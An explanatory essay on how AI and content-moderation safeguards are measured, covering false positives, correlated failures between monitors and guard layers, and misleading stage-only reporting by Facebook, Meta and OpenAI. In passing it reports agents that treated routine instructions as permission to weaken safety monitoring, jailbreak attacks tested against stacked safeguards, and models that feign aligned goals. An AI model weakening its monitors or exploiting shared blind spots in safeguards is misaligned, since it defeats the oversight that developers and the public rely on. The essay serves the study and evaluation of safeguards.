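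It's often easier to compare pipelines by the number of wrongful actions for each violation caught. Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding agents and 81 of them go wrong, which is about the share of bad runs in StepShield's largest test set. If the company shut down every agent that a detector flagged, the results would be:

| Detector | Bad runs shut down | Harmless runs shut down | Harmless runs per bad run |
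| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 847 text-matching rules | 70 | 715 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77 | 51 | 0.7 |

Even with the much better detector, about 40% of the shutdowns would stop an agent that was working properly. A shutdown can itself cause damage, for example by interrupting an agent halfway through moving a database.

The intervention itself also affects how much legitimate work is lost. Fayyazi and colleagues tried steering every turn they regenerated, whether or not the detector had flagged it. On Qwen3.8, the share of authorised turns in which the agent made progress fell from 84% to 35%. When they steered only the flagged turns, the share was 80%.

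The harm to a wrongly flagged user depends on the action taken. Someone whose message is blocked can rephrase it, but someone who loses an account may lose years of work. A mistaken police referral exposes private conversations and can bring officers to the person's door. Requiring stronger evidence for more serious actions therefore makes sense, as does reporting the error rate for each action separately.

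Mistakes are especially hard to avoid when real threats are rare. Suppose reviewers look at 50,000 accounts with violent content, and 20 of the users are planning an attack:

| Referral policy | Planned attacks referred | Other users referred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: refers 80% of real threats and 1% of other users | 16 of 20 | 500 |
| Flexible: refers 95% of real threats and 5% of other users | 19 of 20 | 2,499 |

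The flexible policy refers three more people who are planning an attack and about 2,000 more who aren't. Many people would accept that trade if a referral led only to a quiet check by trained officers. It would be harder to defend if officers arrived armed, or if the extra reports lengthened the police's own review queue and delayed their response to real threats.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To judge the policy, outsiders would need figures that are not public: how many accounts the reviewers considered, how many referrals the police found justified, and how many serious threats turned up among the accounts OpenAI decided not to refer.

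## Whether safeguards fail on the same cases

A second layer can help only with violations that get past the first. Suppose one layer misses 10% of violations and another misses 20%. Multiplying the rates gives a combined miss rate of 2%, but that assumes the second layer catches the same share of the first layer's misses as of other violations. The actual combined rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how much the two layers' misses overlap.

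### The term that multiplication leaves out

If two layers have miss rates a and b on the same set of cases, then:

P(both miss) = ab + covariance

The covariance is positive when the layers tend to miss the same cases, zero when they miss independently, and negative when they tend to miss different ones. The overlap also has limits:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b)

The share of violations that both layers miss is highest when the weaker layer misses everything the better layer misses, in which case the weaker layer adds nothing. The lowest possible share is usually zero, but if one layer misses 70% of violations and the other misses 60%, at least 30% must get past both.

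The phi correlation (φ) puts the covariance on a standard scale:

φ = (P(both miss) − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

For the layers that miss 10% and 20%, here is what φ means per 1,000 violations:

| Overlap | Both layers miss | φ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | −0.17 |
| What independence predicts | 20 | 0 |
| Half of the better layer's misses | 50 | 0.25 |
| All of the better layer's misses | 100 | 0.67 |

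φ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate, so even complete overlap gives 0.67 here.

A small φ has the largest relative effect when misses are rare. If two layers each miss half of all violations, a φ of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 25% to 27.5%. If each layer misses 1%, the same φ raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 0.11%, about eleven times the rate if misses were independent.

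A second layer can still help when it misses many of the same cases as the first. In the third row of the table, the weaker layer stops 50 of the 100 violations that the better one missed. It would have stopped 80 if the two layers failed independently.

### Why unrelated safeguards miss the same cases

Two filters can have nothing in common and still fail together, because some cases are hard for almost any filter. Here are three invented filters, each of which misses 7.8% of violations overall:

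| Type of violation | Share of violations | Filter A misses | Filter B misses | Filter C misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Heavy slang | 10% | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| Very long texts | 10% | 2% | 2% | 60% |

If the filters err independently within each row, filters A and B both miss 3.64% of violations, nearly all of them slang. This is six times the 0.61% that multiplying the overall miss rates predicts for any two filters. A's and B's misses are correlated (φ = 0.42) even though neither filter influences the other, because a message that A misses is probably slang, which B is also more likely to miss.

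This is the idea behind a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain in detail. The model concerns separately written programs for the same task. Each input has a "difficulty", the probability that a randomly chosen program will fail on it. For two programs written independently:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

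The variance can't be negative, so independent development never does better than the multiplication rule in this model, and it matches the rule only if every input is equally hard. For filters A and B, the variance is 3.03%, which is the whole gap between 0.61% and 3.64%.

Rare inputs can largely determine how often two programs fail together. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Adding the second program therefore prevents only about a third of the first program's failures.

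Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. Cases that are hard for one team may then be easy for the other, so the variance becomes a covariance between two sets of difficulties, which can be negative. For example, filters A and C struggle with different violations, and only 0.27% of violations get past both, less than half of what independence predicts. Designers can therefore aim to do better than independence by combining safeguards with different weaknesses.

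### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write separate versions of the same program and putting their outputs to a vote. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. The expected gain depended on separately written programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

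Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. That count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so chance can't explain it. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

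Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong with limited numerical precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams didn't prevent shared mistakes.

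The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also warned against concluding that multiple versions never work. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson grouped their programs into threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups of three were still worse than some single programs, so the average gain doesn't guarantee that a particular system will benefit.

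### One cause, several failures

Difficulty is one source of joint failure. Another is a common cause, such as a power cut that disables two alarms. Reliability engineers describe its effect with the beta factor, β, which Yang defines as the probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. For two identical safeguards that each fail with probability q, a simple version of the calculation is:

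P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, both safeguards fail together 0.108% of the time, compared with 0.01% under independence. Common causes produce more than 90% of these joint failures. Adding a third identical safeguard would lower the figure only to 0.100%, because the common cause would disable it too, so removing that cause would help far more.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists things that AI systems can share and that could make them fail together, including training data, a base model, a training method, and the surrounding software and instructions. Its example is a company that uses one AI model to write code and another to check it. Standards for independent checking require separate staff, management and budgets, but two organisations can do all of this and still license the same model, with the same blind spots.

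AI systems that write, defend and test software may fail together. Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured all three at once. There is evidence for parts of it. Ghanem cites two 2026 repeats of the Knight and Leveson experiment that used AI coding agents instead of students and found substantial common failure.

The monitored system can cause more than one safeguard to fail at once. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. If an agent breaks a rule and disables the monitor that would have caught it, the agent's own compliance and the monitor fail for the same reason, and testing them separately would not reveal this.

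### The two checks around GPT-5.6

OpenAI's system card gives the GPT-5.6 monitor's recall for prompts (what the user writes), for generations (what the model writes) and overall. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the two checks' misses overlap. If the checks missed cases independently, and a case counts as caught when either check flags it, overall recall would be 1 minus the product of the two miss rates. For cybersecurity, that is 1 − (0.251 × 0.202), or about 95%.

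| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall on prompts | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| Recall on generations | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| Overall recall if the checks were independent | 94.9% | 98.7% |
| Overall recall reported | 80.6% | 94.8% |
| φ implied by these figures | 0.82 | 0.39 |

In both domains, the monitor misses about four times as many cases as independence would predict. The overlap between the two checks' misses is larger in cybersecurity. Out of 1,000 cases there, the check on generations would miss 202, and the check on prompts would catch 8 of those. In biology, the check on generations would miss 103, and the check on prompts would catch 51 of those.

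The calculation assumes that a flag from either check counts as a catch and that all three rows use the same test set, but the card doesn't state either. The reported figures are mathematically possible under these assumptions, though that doesn't prove the assumptions are true. If the rows cover different cases, the φ values are invalid.

If the assumptions hold, heavy overlap is not very surprising. OpenAI describes one monitoring system that scans the messages in a conversation, so the two checks probably share models and a definition of what counts as harmful. The test set also mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. Mixing easy and hard cases can by itself make the checks' failures correlate, so the figures can't show whether the checks share a flaw or some cases are harder for both to detect.

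A reader shouldn't combine the two recall figures by multiplication. Doing so with only the prompt and generation rows for cybersecurity could lead them to expect a miss rate of 5%, but the reported rate is 19.4%.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards around the Vicuna model tried to separate shared weaknesses from shared difficulty. They distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse:

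- Does the same harmful request succeed against both safeguards when the attacker can write a different prompt for each?
- Does the same prompt get past both safeguards?
- How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed?

To use the joint-failure formula, we need to know whether the safeguards fail on identical prompts. Safeguards can overlap in one sense but not in another. For example, two safeguards could each fail on some wording of every harmful request, but on different wordings, so that each would catch the prompts the other missed.

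To test whether safeguards fail on the same requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded against each safeguard and calculated the correlation (φ) for all 21 pairs of safeguards. They also ran the same automated attack three times against the undefended model and compared the runs to see how much correlation would appear without safeguards.

| Comparison | φ |
| --- | --- |
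| Repeated runs on the undefended model | 0.620 on average (0.564 to 0.658) |
| 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model | 0.488 to 0.646 |
| 6 pairs that include the guard model | 0.014 to 0.110 |

Two control runs with no safeguard present agree with a φ of about 0.6, because some requests succeed easily and others rarely do. A φ of 0.6 between two safeguards is therefore not strong evidence of a shared weakness. Five pairs of safeguards scored above 0.620, the highest by only 0.026. The three control values span 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair is 0.343 wide, so no pair's association clearly exceeds what the attack produces on its own.

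The safeguards are still far from independent, since independent safeguards would have a φ of about zero. The experiment can't show that a particular combination of safeguards causes the correlation. Difficulty explains much of the correlation. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a separate statistical model, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation.

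The guard model's values are low simply because it stopped nearly everything in this test, leaving few failures that other safeguards could share. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether its rare failures would coincide with those of another strong safeguard. φ is undefined for a safeguard that never fails, so this kind of study is least informative about the most effective safeguards.

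On identical prompts, φ ranged from 0.016 to 1.000, but the perfect score belonged to the two safeguards that never acted.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the comparison of requests using another attack method and found the same pattern. The control was lower, at 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.030. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded too rarely to give a clear answer. The three control values there were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, and the first two runs alone would have given a misleadingly neat result.

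The AI grader gave a different verdict on about 5% of repeated calls. A human annotator relabelled many of the hardest responses, which lowered the control to 0.594 and left none of the 15 pairs above it, so the main conclusion still held. Both models are small and old, and the tests used single messages, so the results may not apply to the layered systems that large companies run today.

#### When overlap is useful

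Overlap among false positives can help users. If the seven safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently, at least one of them would have refused 81 of the 100 in the test set. Because they tended to refuse the same prompts, the figure was 60, but extra refusals in the assembled stack cancelled this advantage. A safeguard that flags different cases from the others may catch more violations, but it may also block more harmless work.

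### Rules and language models

Yang compared two kinds of safeguard for AI agents. One was a layer of 174 fixed rules that search a proposed action for suspicious text, and the other was language models acting as judges. The main analysis used four judges and 560 actions that should have been blocked, and it included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

| Pair | Individual miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
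| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 6 | 29 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 8 | 7 |

The rules were slightly worse than Claude Haiku on their own but much more useful as a partner for Claude Opus. To express this, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

Equivalent layers = ln P(both miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. Two independent layers score 2. The two Claude judges score ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Adding the second judge therefore gives roughly a third of the benefit of adding an independent layer.

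The pattern held for the other pairs. When Yang counted an escalation to a human as a miss, pairs of judges scored 1.22 to 1.44, and rules paired with a judge scored 1.86 to 2.09. The median φ was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for rules paired with a judge. Pairing judges from different companies made little difference. An OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge together scored only 1.26.

These results also show that a better detector doesn't always make a better pipeline. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but for any group of three judges, they caught no action that both the group and the existing rules had missed. A company that tracked only the rule layer's recall would have counted the extra rules as progress. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions, still caught a few that groups of judges had missed.

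#### How far the result goes

Yang did not establish that rules and judges miss cases independently. Yang decided in advance that a pair of safeguards would pass only if the odds of one missing a case differed by at most a factor of two depending on whether the other had missed it. No pair passed after correction for multiple tests. Three of the four pairs had samples too small to pass even if the measured association had been zero.

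The result was also weaker on outside data. Yang's three main sets of actions came from the project that built the rules. On 558 risky code snippets from another team, every safeguard missed most cases. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49 on these snippets, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with a judge than judges did with each other, but they no longer looked close to independent.

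A layer can be independent of the others and still be ineffective. On one set of actions, mostly about cloud systems, the rules missed 53% of those they should have blocked. Two independent filters that each miss 30% of violations let 9% through, while two that each miss 5% let through at most 5%, even if they miss exactly the same ones.

Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether actions escalated to a human counted as caught or missed. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 actions, and its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The right way to count them depends on whether a human reviewer exists and makes good decisions.

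Correlations were more stable than miss rates. When Yang reran the Claude judges with fixed model versions, an older version of Claude Sonnet missed 21 of the 560 actions, compared with 95 for the newer version in the main test. Pairs of judges still scored 1.20 to 1.37, and rules paired with a judge still scored 1.88 to 2.18. This suggests that the difference between rules and judges didn't depend on one model version.

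The reason the judges agree is less clear. Yang estimates that shared difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how the study measures difficulty and counts escalations. The rest might come from something the judges have in common or from difficulty that the measure failed to capture.

### Failures that alignment techniques share

The same problem arises for the training methods that are supposed to make a model safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten would fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed in the same conditions.

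Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques share almost all of their failure conditions: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three build on the usual way of training language models and rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

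Other combinations look more promising, such as AI debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering reads and changes a model's internal activations. It doesn't rely on honest debaters, but it might fail on a model that learned to deceive early in training. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the two techniques share only one clear failure condition, which is that a model may behave well in training and then apply what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

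This argument about plausible failures is exploratory and has no experiments behind it. A shared condition doesn't mean that two techniques will fail at the same moment, so nobody can calculate φ from the comparison. The comparison is more useful for deciding which combinations to test.

### Whether separate training reduces dependence

Building safeguards from different parts should remove some common causes of failure. Different teams could train them on different data, starting from different models, and compare them with fixed rules or formal proofs. For instance, if two filters learned from the same mislabelled examples, training one of them on fresh labels would stop that mistake from affecting both.

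The evidence suggests that developing safeguards separately is often not enough to make them fail on different cases. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked apart and still made the same mistakes, and Yang's judges from different companies still missed the same actions. Results were more encouraging for safeguards that work differently, such as rules paired with a language model. Separate training doesn't make hard cases easier, but a safeguard that uses a different method may have trouble with different cases.

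Ghanem proposes a direct measure, the coincident-failure ratio. In the version for an AI that writes code and another that checks it, the ratio is:

ρ = checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws / checker's miss rate on flaws from an independent source

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A higher ratio means the writer and checker tend to fail together, and a lower one means the checker is especially good at finding this writer's flaws. For two filters, the equivalent ratio is the second filter's miss rate on violations the first filter missed, divided by its miss rate on all violations.

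Suppose filter B misses 10% of violations in general, and testers collect 200 violations that filter A missed. If B misses about 20 of them, the ratio of its miss rate on these cases to its general miss rate is 1. If it misses 80, the ratio is 4, and the two filters together miss four times as many violations as multiplying their miss rates would predict. Testing B on A's misses takes far fewer new labels than looking for joint failures in a random sample, provided that the 200 cases fairly represent what A misses.

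To show that separate training caused an improvement, a developer would need to compare two pairs of filters on the same new cases. One pair would share training data or a base model, and the other would not. The individual miss rates should be similar in both pairs, since φ and the ratio also depend on those rates. Comparing the pairs within each type of violation would keep a change in the mix of easy and hard cases from looking like a change in the filters. If the separately trained pair consistently had fewer joint misses, that would support the claim that separate training caused the improvement.

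The comparison has to be repeated when the filters change. If both teams later retrain on the same list of reported failures, they may give their filters a common blind spot that the original test couldn't have found.

Whether two safeguards fail independently is harder to test when failures are very rare. If two filters each miss one violation in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss about one in a million, so even a test with a million violations might find no joint misses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. A developer who multiplies two such miss rates to claim a one-in-a-million leak rate is relying on an assumption that ordinary testing can't confirm.

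A low average correlation also gives limited protection against a user who chooses what to send. In the invented example, 3.6% of all violations get past both filters A and B, but a user who writes only in heavy slang would get 36% past them. With filters A and C, that user would get only 1.2% past both. The joint miss rate on the worst type of violation is therefore a better guide for choosing a pair than the average φ.

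## How reporting only the stronger stage can mislead

A company that has measured every stage can still mislead people by choosing which results to publish, even if everything it publishes is true. Suppose 1,000 of the messages a service handles are violations. Its monitor flags 980 of them, a recall of 98%. The service blocks 539 of those 980 in time, an enforcement reliability of 55%. The pipeline therefore prevents 54% of violations, and 461 get through.

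The company could accurately announce either of these:

- "Our monitor detects 98% of violations."
- "99.995% of the messages we deliver follow our rules."

Readers could not work out the 54% from either headline figure. The 98% measures only detection, not enforcement. The 99.995% compares the 461 leaks with nearly 10 million delivered messages. Violations are so rare that the service would score 99.99% on this measure with no safeguards at all.

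If the two rates were swapped, so that recall was 55% and enforcement reliability 98%, the company could announce that it stops 98% of the violations it detects. It would still prevent only 54% of all violations, because the monitor would miss 450 of them, which the 98% figure leaves out.

A system could also have 99.9% uptime while 441 blocks arrive too late. OpenAI listed "system reliability" for ChatGPT agent without defining it, and this may be a similar figure.

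An easy test set makes the stronger stage look better than it is. Suppose the monitor's 98% recall was measured on openly worded requests, but a third of real violations are disguised and the monitor flags only 60% of those. Its recall in real use is then 85%, and with the same enforcement the pipeline prevents 47% of violations.

Some metrics are perfect however well the monitor works. If the system blocks only flagged messages, the company could truthfully report that its monitor had flagged 100% of blocked messages, even if the monitor missed almost every harmful one.

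### Facebook's 97%

On a press call about Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2021) on 18 August 2021, Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, said Facebook's own systems had detected over 97% of the hate speech it acted on, without needing a user to report it. Facebook calls this share its "proactive rate", and in 2017 it was 24%. Facebook removed 31.5 million pieces of hate speech from its platform in the second quarter of 2021, according to Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021*.

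In October 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist, revealed that she had copied tens of thousands of pages of the company's internal research. Her lawyers had filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accusing Facebook of misleading investors. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes an internal study that estimated Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech. Another document estimated that it deleted less than 5%, and called this "an optimistic estimate". A 2021 study quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower* estimated that Facebook might act on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of violence and incitement.

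The 97% and the internal estimates can all be true. If the 31.5 million removals were 5% of all hate speech posted that quarter, the numbers would look like this:

| | Posts | Share of removed hate speech | Share of all hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook found it first and removed it | 30.6 million | 97% | 4.9% |
| Facebook removed it after a user report | 0.9 million | 3% | 0.15% |
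| Facebook left it up | 598.5 million | not counted | 95% |

This is only an illustration, because the estimates may cover a different period and may not count posts. The Wall Street Journal also reported on the documents, but accounts of its article differ on what was measured. OODA Loop describes the 3% to 5% as a share of the views that hate speech received, while ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* describes a low single-digit percentage of posts that broke the rules.

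The proactive rate is the share of the content Facebook acted on that was found by its own systems rather than through user reports. It leaves out posts that Facebook never acted on, so the rate would have been 100% if the company had ignored every user report.

The denominator is also easy to misstate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told Congress in 2020 that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. As worded, that figure would measure enforcement, but it was probably an earlier proactive rate, which is the share of removed hate speech that Facebook had found before users did.

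#### Facebook's reply

Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that people should judge the company by prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. Hate speech prevalence was 0.05%, down by almost half in three quarters. He had already called prevalence the company's "primary metric" on the August call, before Haugen went public, so this defence didn't originate as a response to the leak.

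Rosen also objected to counting only removals. Facebook can show a post to fewer people when it suspects hate speech but isn't confident enough to remove the post. A lower bar for removal would catch more hate speech, but it would also remove posts by people describing or condemning hate speech.

Prevalence is the better guide to what users are likely to see, and the internal estimates may not count the benefit of showing a post to fewer people. But prevalence can't replace recall, because it also depends on how much hate speech people post. A prevalence of 0.05% could mean that hate speech would otherwise have received 1% of views and Facebook prevented 95% of those. It could also mean that hate speech would have received 0.053% of views and Facebook prevented 5% of those.

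An average can also hide heavy exposure for some users. When Facebook introduced the hate speech figure in November 2020, it was 10 to 11 views per 10,000. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, objected that Facebook's algorithms can amplify exposure for people who already look for such content, according to Fortune (2020). It calculated that total hate speech views could be as high as 10 billion a week. Facebook replied that nobody should use the metric to make assumptions about the average user's experience.

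#### What Meta reports now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since added a figure for mistaken removals. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. The report's overview also covers prevalence but gives no recall.

Mistaken removals can look common or negligible, depending on whether they are measured as a share of removals or of all content. A precision of 91% means that about 9% of removals were wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) instead gives the share of all content that Meta wrongly removed, which was less than 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. The figures cover different periods but are compatible, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content for breaking its rules that quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

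Measured prevalence can also change when users' exposure doesn't. In late 2025, the figure for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample.

The proactive rate is still in use. Meta reports that it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Readers can't tell from these figures how many scam ads Meta missed.

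### Two benchmarks from 2026

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, reports a perfect detection rate but warns readers not to be impressed by it. The study uses a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes, a language model proposes a purity target for each product. A safety gate runs a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead with those targets and blocks them if the copy breaks any of nine limits.

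The detection rate over 1,839 proposals was 1 "by construction", because the evaluation labelled proposals as unsafe using the safety margins that the gate had calculated. The gate's decisions and the labels could differ only if the records contained an error, so the test checked the logs. A confidence interval doesn't reveal this problem, since the one for a companion figure, the intercept rate, runs from 1.000 to 1.000.

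The reference labels used for scoring do not cover the dangerous misses. In some runs, the plant drifts away from its target and the language model keeps treating the drifted state as the new target. Each early proposal looks safe for the next 30 minutes, but together they take the plant out of its safe range. In every such run, the gate allowed these early proposals before it began blocking.

The number of blocks is a poor measure as well. The gate blocked 590 proposals:

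| What happened after the block | Blocks |
| --- | --- |
| The gate replaced an off-target proposal with the normal target | 318 |
| The gate replaced the normal target with itself | 221 |
| The run ended because the gate had no safe target to fall back on | 51 |

The 221 blocks in the middle row changed nothing. They happened because the normal target is exactly at a safety limit, so tiny deviations counted as violations.

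The evidence that the gate helps comes from running the plant with and without it. In the conditions where the drift was first found, the gate cut the 95th percentile of the control error from 11.5 to 0.77.

In *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement*, Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri (2026) tested software that decides which radio operators may transmit and suspends those that interfere with protected users, such as weather radars. Detecting a violation and deciding on a response took an average of 0.028 milliseconds with one operator and 1.682 milliseconds with 500.

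The two researchers ran 500 trials at each of five sizes but timed only the 42 to 59 per size in which the software detected a violation. Most of the other trials probably contained nothing to stop, since only 10% of the scenarios in their harshest stress test broke the interference limit. Even so, the timings don't measure how often the software fails to stop a violation, because a missed violation has no recorded delay. The researchers say the figures also leave out network and human delays and don't measure enforcement in the field.

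Timing only the detected cases can make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose a monitor stops 60 of 100 violations, each after one second. An upgrade lets it also stop 20 harder ones, each after 30 seconds. The average delay rises from 1 second to about 8, even though the monitor stops more violations. Reporting the share of all violations stopped by a deadline avoids this problem. The share stopped within one second stays at 60%, and the share stopped within 30 seconds rises from 60% to 80%.

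An earlier version of the spectrum study had a different problem. It reported that the software protected existing users 100% of the time, but its scenarios didn't deliberately place any operator in a protected frequency band. The new tests did:

| Test | Scenarios without a violation |
| --- | --- |
| No overlap with protected bands | 100% |
| Strong overlap | 99.47% |
| An aggressive operator placed close to a protected user | 90.00% |

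Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri kept the old result only to check that the original software ran as before. They also point out that the earlier enforcement time of 47 milliseconds was a design target, not a measurement.

### What EU rules require

Platforms publish the accuracy figures required by the EU's Digital Services Act in their transparency reports. According to the European Commission, the largest platforms must publish these reports twice a year and other services once a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template, in which platforms also describe their automated tools, their precise purposes and any safeguards. The first reports in this format were due in early 2026.

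The Digital Services Act doesn't define "accuracy", as Agarwal and colleagues noted. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that the law also doesn't specify the data that platforms should use or who decides the correct answers, so it "allows for deficient reporting".

The accuracy, precision and recall that platforms have to report also measure classification. A platform could report all three correctly without showing whether it removed posts before many people had seen them.

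Outsiders can check for mistaken removals more easily than for missed violations. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number and success rate of appeals to examine whether a spike in Meta's enforcement came from blocking more innocent posts. Appeals can't be used in the same way to check for violations that a platform left up, because there is no removal to appeal.

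The EU's rules for AI models are less specific about measurement. The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. Its code of practice lists four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the law doesn't specify which technical tests provide meaningful evidence about these risks (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*). Companies usually choose the tests in their own reports and decide how to combine the scores.

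The scoring method can change a safety result a lot. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, rewording each item in several ways and placing it in a simulated work setting. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each item instead of averaging its answers, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. These scores cover only the models' answers, not the monitors and blocks around a commercial product.

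Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore a dashboard of the results. Twenty agreed they understood what the score meant, but only ten agreed they understood what it did not represent. The convenience sample was small, but it suggests that a company can't rely on readers to notice a missing stage.

### What OpenAI's system cards disclose

OpenAI's reporting has varied between system cards. Its July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent gave separate recall figures for two monitoring tiers.

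OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) gives detailed figures for the model but not for the cybersecurity safeguards around it. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. According to the card, this estimate covers the model alone, and other safeguards should lower the rate in use. On two sets of challenging cybersecurity prompts, the model gave safe responses 97.8% and 98.7% of the time.

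The card explains how the two tiers of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor work but doesn't report the monitor's recall. It also describes account reviews, warnings and bans, but not how often they stop a violation in time. Some message blocks are asynchronous, meaning the check runs alongside the conversation, so a block may come too late. Readers therefore can't calculate a prevention rate from the card.

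The GPT-5.6 card in July 2026 provided more data, including a combined recall for the monitor and the success rate of one attack with and without blocking, which comes closer to an end-to-end result. None of these figures is the share of flagged violations that OpenAI stopped in time.

### The case for keeping stage figures private

Stage figures can help attackers choose which stage to attack. Someone who knew that the invented pipeline detects 98% of violations but stops only 55% of those it detects would stop trying to fool the monitor and look for ways to finish before the block takes effect. Recall for each type of violation would be even more useful to them. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report on GPT-5.4, saying that the full version includes details that could help attackers.

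A company that published the 54% could also lose customers to a rival with the same pipeline that advertised only its 98% recall. Requiring every company to report the same figures would remove much of that disadvantage.

Security is a better reason to withhold stage figures than to withhold the end-to-end prevention rate. From a published rate of 54%, the public can see that nearly half of violations get through, but an attacker can't work out whether detection or enforcement is weak. Companies could publish that rate and show the stage figures to auditors in confidence.

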